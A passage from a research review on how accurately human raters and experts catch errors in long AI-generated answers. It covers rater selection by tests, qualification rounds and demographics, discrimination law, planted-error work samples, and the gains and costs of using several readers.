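| First AI review | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Second AI review | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Third AI review | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

In the first AI review, the AI judged roughly 73% of the hidden claims correctly. After seeing its verdicts, the experts corrected their own mistake on 22% of the claims and switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one on only 3%. But when the AI was wrong, the final verdict was also wrong about half the time, mostly because the expert had made the same mistake.

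The study had no group of experts who rechecked the claims without AI, so some of the improvement could come from taking another look, though the later rounds took relatively little time. The results still show that the same people can catch far more errors under different working conditions.

Experts also miss errors when they check an AI system's judgments instead of its prose. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the ratings that were wrong by four points but only 29% of those wrong by two. They rarely revised their own ratings, so catching an error did not always affect what they did next.

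Reviewers did better in a small study of hospital notes. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes, one of which recorded a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the invented treatment, and the least experienced left it in. One error and six physicians are too few to estimate how often physicians catch such errors, but these physicians could compare the note with what had happened to the patient, which many raters cannot do.

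Omissions may be harder to catch than false statements. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, explains that the reader has to notice what is missing rather than correct what is there. AI reviewers also struggle with omissions. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were deletions of information from a paper. The reading experiments described earlier mostly used wrong or contradictory words, so they cannot show which readers are likely to notice a missing warning.

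### Disagreement among expert readers

Often nobody can say for certain which of two long documents is better, so researchers measure whether experts agree. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, write 135 proposals for AI safety research. The 10 researchers who rated the proposals had between six months and four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

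From these scores, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals in which one was clearly preferred, and estimated that other experienced researchers would choose the same one 77% of the time. This estimate doesn't describe ordinary rating, because they included a pair only if a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and that researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points. Before the discussion and without any filtering, the researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs written for the same prompt, compared with 50% expected by chance.

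The next table shows how often a researcher's preference matched those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It may have helped among strongly confident researchers, but the 59% and 68% figures come from 76 and 65 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, judgments that researchers held with strong confidence after a discussion were more likely to be shared by other researchers. In the garden-path experiments, by contrast, students were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Researchers often know when they are unsure whether a project matters, but someone who has misread a sentence usually has no reason to doubt their reading.

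Baig and colleagues also used AI to sort the transcripts of the discussions by the cause of the disagreement. In 17% of the disagreements, one of the two researchers had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both found the text confusing. More often, the researchers had different expectations about what would work (23%) or weighed a project's importance, novelty and feasibility differently (21%).

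So trained researchers misread documents in their own field often enough to affect their ratings. But the 17% is a share of their disagreements, not of all the proposals they read. It also leaves out any mistake that both researchers made, because it would not have caused a disagreement.

The best AI model Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and most of the others did about as well as chance. GPT-6 Astra did much better in *InsightPro*, possibly because the ideas there came from six different systems and may have varied more in quality, which would make them easier to rank. AI graders may therefore be able to replace people for some kinds of document but not others.

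### Cognitive and vocabulary tests

Much of the evidence on what predicts a rater's accuracy comes from crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for small payments, and most of it predates today's chatbots. In *CrowdCog*, Hettiachchi, Van Berkel and colleagues (2020) tested whether brief cognitive tests could match these workers to suitable tasks. In an earlier experiment behind this work, 102 workers took five tests lasting about six minutes in total, which included naming the colour of printed words and saying whether an item matched the one shown three items earlier. Their test scores correlated at .47 with their average accuracy on five tasks, including proofreading 12 sentences.

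With 102 people, the true correlation could plausibly be between about .30 and .61. *CrowdCog* then used similar tests to assign tasks to workers as they arrived, in a study of 574 people. Performance was 5% to 20% better than when workers got tasks at random or without regard to their scores. The four tasks were classifying items, counting, transcribing text and judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, and none involved looking for errors in a long text.

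As in the conflict-monitoring study by Brothers and colleagues, the correlation may partly reflect how hard people tried. If so, the tests would be less predictive among people who have already shown they take the work seriously.

Samimi, Ravana and colleagues come closer to testing reading skill in *Effects of objective and subjective competence*. In their 2010s experiment, crowdworkers read web documents and decided whether each was relevant to a given topic. They also took a vocabulary test, choosing the closest synonym for each of 10 words. The researchers dropped work submitted with a vocabulary score of 3 or less, since guessing would give about 2.5. That left 147 workers, who completed 319 sets of four documents.

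Vocabulary scores correlated at .32 with accuracy, measured as agreement with an expert assessor. Workers who scored 9 or 10 on the vocabulary test agreed with the expert 76% of the time, compared with 62% for those who scored between 4 and 8. Two experts typically agree with each other on 70% to 80% of such judgments, so the high-scoring workers agreed with the expert about as often as another expert would.

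The link could be stronger than .32, because chance strongly affects an accuracy score based on four documents. But some workers completed several sets, and the analysis treated each set as if it came from a different person, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Skimming also works better for deciding whether a document is on topic than for checking each statement in it.

Samimi and colleagues also asked the workers to rate themselves after each document, from 1 (low) to 4 (high).

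| Self-rating | Accuracy by confidence in the judgment | Accuracy by knowledge of the topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 66% |
| 2 | 60% | 75% |
| 3 | 69% | 71% |
| 4 | 73% | 60% |

Confident workers were more accurate, but those who claimed to know the most about the topic were the least accurate. They may have overestimated their knowledge, or they may have known enough to disagree with the expert for good reasons. Either way, an employer who asked applicants what they know would learn little about their accuracy.

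### Qualification rounds

Researchers can also test people on a small amount of the work itself. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, did this to find crowdworkers who could evaluate summaries of documents. They admitted only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. The selection then had two stages:

1. **Qualification:** Workers studied examples and explained the instructions in their own words. They then judged three summaries on six points, including grammar and whether everything in the summary appeared in the document. A highlighted instruction in the last document told them to ignore the task and pick particular answers, which exposed anyone who was not reading.
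2. **Endurance:** Those who made at most one mistake rated 40 summaries of 10 documents, which took about an hour.

Of 200 workers, 62 failed to follow the highlighted instruction, even though they all had excellent records on the platform. Only 26 qualified for the endurance stage, and 12 finished it. The process cost $514, or about $43 for each worker who passed.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the 12 a new task, comparing the information in pairs of summaries, and eight of them completed it. Agreement among those eight was .53, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Among 276 workers who had not gone through the selection, it was .08.

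The selection process found workers who rated consistently, but they may not have rated accurately. Raters who all look for the same words in two summaries can agree closely without checking whether the summaries mean the same thing. On a sample of 50 questions, the selected workers' ratings had a correlation of .03 with experts' judgments, though the estimate is imprecise and the true correlation could be anywhere from −.61 to .65. GPT-4, now an old model, had a correlation of .83 with the experts on the same sample, with a range of .41 to .96.

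Reading time was of limited use for finding careless workers. One person in the endurance stage often submitted ratings before they could have finished reading the document, and removing that person raised agreement from .40 to .45. But when Zhang and colleagues removed the fastest and least active people from the unselected group, agreement hardly changed.

### Age, first language and education

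The experiment with 102 crowdworkers found no significant effect of age, gender or education on accuracy. This is weak evidence that age makes no difference, because Tibken and colleagues' results on finding contradictions implied a correlation of about .18 between age group and performance, and a study of 102 people would miss a correlation that size more than half the time.

Evidence on first language is even more indirect, because studies of crowdworkers often record where people live instead of what language they grew up with. Samimi and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Kazai and colleagues in which location had the strongest link with accuracy of any demographic factor. American and European workers were the most accurate and Asian workers the least. But American and European workers were also more likely to do a version of the task that had stricter quality controls and excluded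 people with poor reputation scores, so the difference may come from the screening.

Attitude to the work may also matter. Samimi and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which people who enjoy demanding mental work agreed with expert assessors more often than people who don't. They also cite a study in which higher pay improved the work of qualified people but attracted more dishonest workers, and another in which it affected only how quickly people finished. The 2013 result and the improvement with higher pay fit the idea that careful reading depends partly on how much effort people choose to make.

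None of these studies gave a reading span test or a standard reading test to people judging long AI outputs, so the link between the reading experiments and rater accuracy is an inference. Samimi and colleagues' vocabulary result and the correlation between vocabulary and proofreading in Shafto's experiment make it more plausible, but the participants in those studies weren't checking an AI's answer.

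Even if the link holds for crowdworkers, it may be weaker for specialists. People with PhD-level training and a published paper probably differ less in vocabulary and reading skill than crowdworkers do, so tests of those abilities would be less useful for telling them apart. Huang and colleagues' experts still accepted many false claims in their own fields. The number of errors specialists catch may depend more on how well they know the particular literature and how long they keep looking for evidence, and tests of vocabulary or memory span don't measure either of these.

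## Ways to choose raters, compared

An employer who wants raters to miss fewer errors has four main options: exclude groups that do worse on average, test general abilities such as vocabulary, test applicants on the rating task itself, or accept a broad range of people and organise the work so that one person's mistakes matter less. Employers can combine these options, which differ greatly in cost and in how many errors they are likely to help raters catch.

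### Filtering by age or native language

Filtering applicants by group takes almost no work, because they can give their age and first language in seconds and nobody has to write or mark a test. In Shafto's experiment, age group predicted proofreading scores about as well as vocabulary did.

But the gain depends on how many weaker readers the filter removes. Suppose one applicant in ten is over 64 and corrects 53% of errors, like Shafto's older group, while the rest correct 66%, like the younger group. The average applicant would correct 64.7%, and rejecting everyone over 64 would raise that to 66%. To gain 1.3 percentage points, the employer would turn away many older applicants who read more carefully than some of the younger people it hired. A lower age limit would remove more applicants, but nobody knows whether that would improve accuracy, because evidence on middle-aged readers is lacking.

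*Rethinking Annotation* (Yoo, Putri and colleagues, 2022) seems to offer stronger support for hiring only native speakers. It compared native speakers with 36 learners of English, Korean or Indonesian. Participants labelled short texts, for instance by saying whether a review was positive or by finding the answer to a question in a passage. Native speakers got 8.5 out of 10 questions right and took 4.1 minutes per ten questions, while learners got 7.5 right and took 6.7 minutes.

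However, intermediate and advanced learners were about equally accurate, and it was mainly beginners who failed on the complex questions. A proficiency test would therefore remove the weakest readers without excluding everyone else who grew up with another language. Working conditions also mattered, as learners with a dictionary got 7.7 questions right and those with a machine translation got 7.3.

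Filtering raters also loses knowledge. Shafto's older adults had larger vocabularies than the younger ones, and a rule about native language could exclude one of the few available experts on a subject. The remaining raters might also judge differently from those excluded. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which people's backgrounds affected how they labelled text. If older people often ask an AI model about their medicines, a panel with no older raters is poorly placed to judge which answers those users would find clear.

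### Discrimination law

In the United States, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination based on national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces both. Most federal discrimination laws apply to businesses with at least 15 employees, according to the EEOC's *Who is an "Employee" Under Federal Employment Discrimination Laws?*, but the age law applies only to those with at least 20.

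However, many raters are independent contractors, and an older EEOC page says the laws it enforces do not protect them. *Are Independent Contractors Protected Against Workplace Bias and Retaliation?* (Chambers, 2026) describes much the same position but notes that many states, notably Maryland and New York, are extending protection to contractors. Calling someone a contractor also doesn't settle the matter, because the Department of Labor's *Myths and Facts* warns that misclassified workers may be legally entitled to employees' protections. A bill that would treat contractors as employees under both laws reached Congress in August 2026, but LegiScan's *US HB10035* (2026) lists it only as introduced.

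Title VII does not mention native language, but Department of Commerce guidance describes accent and fluency as closely associated with national origin. According to an older EEOC page, employers can require fluent English only if people need it to do the job effectively. Checking long English answers probably meets that condition. Requiring raters to have grown up speaking English is harder to defend, because it excludes fluent people whom a proficiency test could identify.

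The EEOC's priorities have changed since it wrote that page. In November 2025, it revised its guidance to emphasise discrimination against American workers and removed a passage about English-only rules, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC, DOJ, and DOL Amplify National Origin Discrimination* (2025). But its chair, Andrea Lucas, said in an EEOC announcement that neither labour costs nor stereotypes justify national-origin discrimination.

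A test that everyone takes can also be unlawful if it disadvantages one group and has too little to do with the job. The EEOC's 1978 guidelines explain how employers can show that a test is job-related. The agency planned to withdraw them, and its agenda projected final action in November 2026, the National Law Review reports. Today's General Counsel's *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority* reports that the agency also proposed withdrawing its 1980 guidelines on national origin. Withdrawing guidelines does not repeal the law, and the employment law firm Littler notes that workers can still bring such claims under federal and state law.

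British law protects more raters. The *Equality Act 2010* bans discrimination by age and by race, which includes nationality and national origins. It covers job applicants and self-employed people hired to do the work personally, as the advisory body Acas (2021) explains. Section 41 also forbids a company to discriminate against workers supplied by another firm, which matters because AI companies often find raters through data companies.

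Raters who are free to turn down tasks may have less protection. The law firm Thompsons describes a case about two court interpreters who had no duty to accept assignments and no right to receive any. The Court of Appeal held that tribunals can consider this when deciding whether the Act protects someone. Citizens Advice's *Step 2* says that a contract letting the worker send a substitute can also complicate a claim.

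British employers can justify an age rule by proving a legitimate need for it. A difference in averages would be a weak justification when the groups overlap as much as Shafto's, because the employer could test each applicant instead.

In the European Union, Directive 2000/78/EC bans age discrimination in access to employment and self-employment, including through selection criteria. It too allows age rules that are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Directive 2000/43/EC bans discrimination by racial or ethnic origin, which a rule that raters must be native speakers could cause indirectly.

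### Testing general abilities

Employers can use a vocabulary or comprehension test to assess each applicant individually. They can buy one with known reliability, give it to people who have never rated anything, and use the same test whatever kind of text the applicants will rate. Shafto, and Samimi and colleagues, found links between vocabulary and accuracy, which suggests that such a test would be of some use.

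Research on hiring in general suggests more modest expectations. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed how well different selection methods predict overall job performance and found that a statistical correction had inflated earlier estimates.

Employees' test scores usually vary less than applicants' scores, which makes a test look less predictive than it is. Researchers had made large corrections for this. But about 80% of the studies tested current employees whom the employer had chosen by other means. The problem is usually small in those studies, so the corrections exaggerated the test's validity.

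| Selection method | Validity, 1998 estimate | Validity, revised estimate | Gap between white and Black people's average scores (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | 0.54 |
| Work-sample test | .54 | .33 | 0.67 |
| General mental ability test | .51 | .31, later .23 | 0.79 |
| Years of experience | .18 | .07 | 0.49 |

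General mental ability covers more than reading, and none of these figures comes from people who rate AI outputs. Still, they suggest that an employer should not count on a validity of .45 from a short vocabulary test. The large gap in average scores also makes a general ability test legally riskier than its neutral appearance suggests. An English vocabulary test would probably also reject second-language readers more often than native readers, and the employer might have to show that the job requires the vocabulary tested.

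Reading span is harder to justify than vocabulary. The test looks nothing like rating, and in the study by Brothers and colleagues, span did not significantly predict who noticed anomalies.

Knowledge tests are closer to the work raters do. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026) set no demographic requirements for people who wanted to judge videos about research papers, but they first had to correctly answer at least seven of ten questions about the background to each paper. This kind of test could identify raters who know enough to recognise a wrong claim, but they can still overlook the word that makes it wrong.

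### Testing the job itself

In a work-sample test, applicants do a piece of the job, which for raters means finding known errors in long texts. The main advantage of this test is that the employer does not need to know why people miss errors. A poor memory, a small vocabulary or little patience should each lower an applicant's score.

Sackett and colleagues found that job-specific methods generally predict performance better than tests of broad abilities. But the revised validity of .33 for work samples is far below the .54 that employers had relied on, and their advantage over general ability tests is not large. Work samples also cost more to develop and do not suit jobs that people learn after being hired.

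Employers can partly solve that last problem by teaching the task first. For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), people judging feedback on stories completed a tutorial, then took a quiz on three stories that experts had already rated. The researchers also checked for unusual results after every batch of work and had other people redo about 360 responses.

Other projects have used similar tests. Workers checking summaries for *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) first passed an English test that copied the task of comparing statements with a text. For *Eye of Judgement* (2025), supervisors tested candidates for the job of rating Russian-language AI outputs. When a candidate's score differed from the reference answer, the supervisor read the candidate's comments to judge how serious the difference was. This selection let the researchers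 use only two raters per item.

Very short tests reveal little. In the endurance test by Zhang and colleagues, workers had to rate the summaries of at least eight documents, about 40 minutes' work, before the researchers could tell that the workers' agreement was better than chance.

### Designing a test with planted errors

A usable test could consist of eight AI answers averaging 750 words. Six would each contain five errors of meaning and two surface errors, such as misspellings or wrong verb endings, and the other two would contain no errors. At the pace Shafto allowed, 50 words a minute, the test would take two hours.

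Shafto's passages were half as long and had an error about every 15 words. Real AI answers usually contain far fewer errors, and a rater who has just read several correct paragraphs may stop expecting one. The proposed test has an error about every 107 words in the six flawed answers. That is still unrealistically frequent, but a test with one error per answer would take days. If raters will read much longer reports, the employer should use fewer and longer texts, so that some contradictory statements are pages apart.

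The errors of meaning should resemble mistakes that AI models make, such as a reversed comparison, a wrong unit, a missing qualifier, a conclusion that contradicts an earlier paragraph, or a warning that appears in the source but not in the answer. Applicants should be able to find every error from the text itself or from a source they receive with it. Otherwise, the test partly measures their prior knowledge of the topic.

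Surface errors, such as misspellings, need a separate score from errors of meaning. They are much easier to catch, so a combined score could make a good speller look like a careful reader. Surface errors are still useful, because someone who misses both kinds may not have been reading at all.

The employer also has to count false alarms, or applicants could pass by marking everything. The eight answers would contain roughly 260 correct sentences. Suppose one applicant catches 18 of the 30 errors of meaning and wrongly marks 2% of the correct sentences, while another catches 21 and wrongly marks 20%. The second finds three more errors but raises about 52 false alarms instead of 5. If both worked as raters, somebody would have to check every false alarm.

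Clean answers show how applicants read when there is nothing to find. Experts should check these answers beforehand, but experts miss errors too. If several applicants mark the same supposedly correct sentence as wrong, the employer should recheck it before counting the marks against them.

Thirty errors of meaning should be enough for a reasonably reliable score. If applicants' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, reliability would be about .75. Shafto's readers varied much more on errors of meaning, with an observed standard deviation of 26 points. A similar spread among applicants would raise reliability to about .90. A pilot would help the employer remove errors that everyone or nobody catches. Splitting the test between two days would make the result depend less on how an applicant felt on a given day.

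The test will lose value as applicants share the answers. An employer could replace a third of the texts in each round and keep the rest to check that the difficulty has not changed. Applicants could also paste the texts into an AI model, so the employer needs to allow the same tools that raters use in the job and make sure nobody uses others.

After hiring, the employer can plant a few errors in the raters' ordinary work. In the summary-checking project, 5% to 10% of each task consisted of hidden questions with known answers. Raters' results on the planted errors would show whether the screening test predicts their accuracy. An employer should check this before relying on a validity of .33 or any other figure from different jobs.

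### Using several readers

A company can also accept that most readers miss a lot and give each answer to more than one of them. Readers in Shafto's study caught an average of 39% of errors of meaning. If three readers each catch errors at that rate and miss them independently, the chance that all three miss the same error is 0.61 × 0.61 × 0.61, or about 23%, so together they would catch about 77%.

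For comparison, hiring the top half of applicants on a test with a validity of .45 raises the average rater's score by 0.36 standard deviations. With Shafto's standard deviation of 26 percentage points, the gain is about 9 points, so one selected reader would catch 48% on average.

| Arrangement | Errors of meaning caught |
|---|---|
| One unselected reader | 39% |
| One reader from the top half, validity .23 | 44% |
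| One reader from the top half, validity .33 | 46% |
| One reader from the top half, validity .45 | 48% |
| Two unselected readers, independent | 63% |
| Three unselected readers, independent | 77% |
| Three readers from the top half, validity .45, independent | 86% |
| Three unselected readers, majority vote | 34% |

An employer using a test with a validity of .45 would have to hire only about one applicant in 700 to reach 77% with a single reader. This estimate assumes that the normal distribution holds at its extreme end.

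Three readers would probably catch fewer than 77% of the errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose each reader catches 68% of the easier half of the errors and 10% of the harder half, which still averages 39%. Three readers would then catch 97% of the easier errors but only 27% of the harder ones, or 62% overall. If everyone caught the same 39% of the errors, extra readers would add nothing. Differences in skill between readers don't make the 77% too high, as long as the company assigns readers at random.

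Barton and Sanford's burial story suggests that some errors are much harder to notice than others. At the detection rates they found, at least one of three independent readers would object to burying "survivors" about 96% of the time, but would object to burying the "surviving dead" only about 54% of the time.

The results from Yoo and colleagues also suggest that raters share mistakes. Individual native speakers were wrong on about 15% of the questions. If three such people made unrelated mistakes, their majority vote should be wrong on about 7 of 120 questions, but native speakers' majority votes were wrong on 19. Voting helped the learners more. Their majority votes were wrong on 21.5 questions on average, which almost closed the gap between the two groups. The comparison is rough because two of the tasks gave individuals partial credit. Some of the shared mistakes may be errors in the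 answer key, since some of the Korean film reviews had unreliable labels.

How a company combines the readings matters as much as how many it has. A majority vote works when most people answer correctly, as they did in that study. But if each reader catches only 39% of errors, at least two of three will catch the same error just 34% of the time, which is worse than using one reader. Averaging three overall scores has a similar weakness, because the one reader who noticed the wrong dose may have little effect on the average. To catch close to 77% of errors, the company has to follow up every flag, even if only one reader raised it.

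Mei and colleagues examined 284 papers in which people evaluated long AI-generated texts. Among papers that reported the number of raters, three was the most common. About 30% of the papers described how disagreements between raters were resolved, most often by majority vote or averaging. None used a statistical power analysis to decide how many texts to evaluate.

Some projects give more weight to raters who seem more competent. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) collected five answers per task from crowdworkers with approval rates above 95% and estimated each worker's competence with a statistical model based mainly on how well workers' answers agreed. This can remove people who answer at random. But if most raters overlook the same error, the model may rate the one who found it as less competent.

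Following up every flag takes time. A 750-word answer has about 38 sentences. Suppose two are wrong, and each reader wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones, which is how often *EduPanel*'s experts objected to correct ratings. Three readers would together flag about 1.5 of the wrong sentences and 10 correct ones. At two minutes per flag, checking would take about 23 minutes, longer than the 15 minutes each reader spent on the answer. A false-alarm rate of 2% would produce only about two false flags. If the person checking wrongly dismisses one real error in ten, detection falls from 77% to about 70%.

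### More time and smaller pieces

More time might help raters who are rushing, but Shafto's participants had plenty of time and still missed most errors of meaning. Asking the same person to read again is likely to help less than asking someone else, because a reader who has accepted the wrong meaning once may well accept it again.

Giving raters one claim at a time makes it harder to skip a sentence, because they have to make a decision about each claim, and leaves them less to remember. But a rater who sees only one paragraph can't notice that it contradicts another or that the answer omits an important warning. The company could put all the statements about the same dose side by side, so that raters don't have to rely on memory, and then have another person read the whole answer for omissions. Detailed checking is expensive, though, because it is slow. The experts in *DeepFact* spent at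 least 25 minutes on each claim.

### Comparing the costs

Suppose a company wants ten raters to check 1,000 answers of 750 words each. Postgraduate experts earned $30 an hour in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework*. At Shafto's pace, reading one answer takes 15 minutes, which costs $7.50 at that rate. Reading every answer once therefore costs $7,500.

Giving the two-hour test to 20 applicants and hiring the best ten would cost $1,200 in pay, plus the work of writing and updating the test. If the test has a validity of .33, it would raise detection by about 7 percentage points. A second reader would add up to 24 points but would cost another $7,500, plus the time spent checking flags. The test is cheaper per extra error caught, especially if the raters stay for later projects. A vocabulary test would cost even less, since it takes minutes and needs no new material.

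Selecting workers beforehand can also be cheaper than discarding bad work later. Zhang and colleagues collected ratings from 276 unselected workers, then kept only those from workers whom a statistical model classified as competent. This kept 19% of the workers and cost $175 per usable worker on each task, compared with $27 for workers selected beforehand. The selected workers also agreed more closely (.53 against .38). When the researchers instead used the median rating from groups of five unselected workers, agreement rose only to .19. But raters can agree without being accurate, so a company would still need to test raters on known errors.
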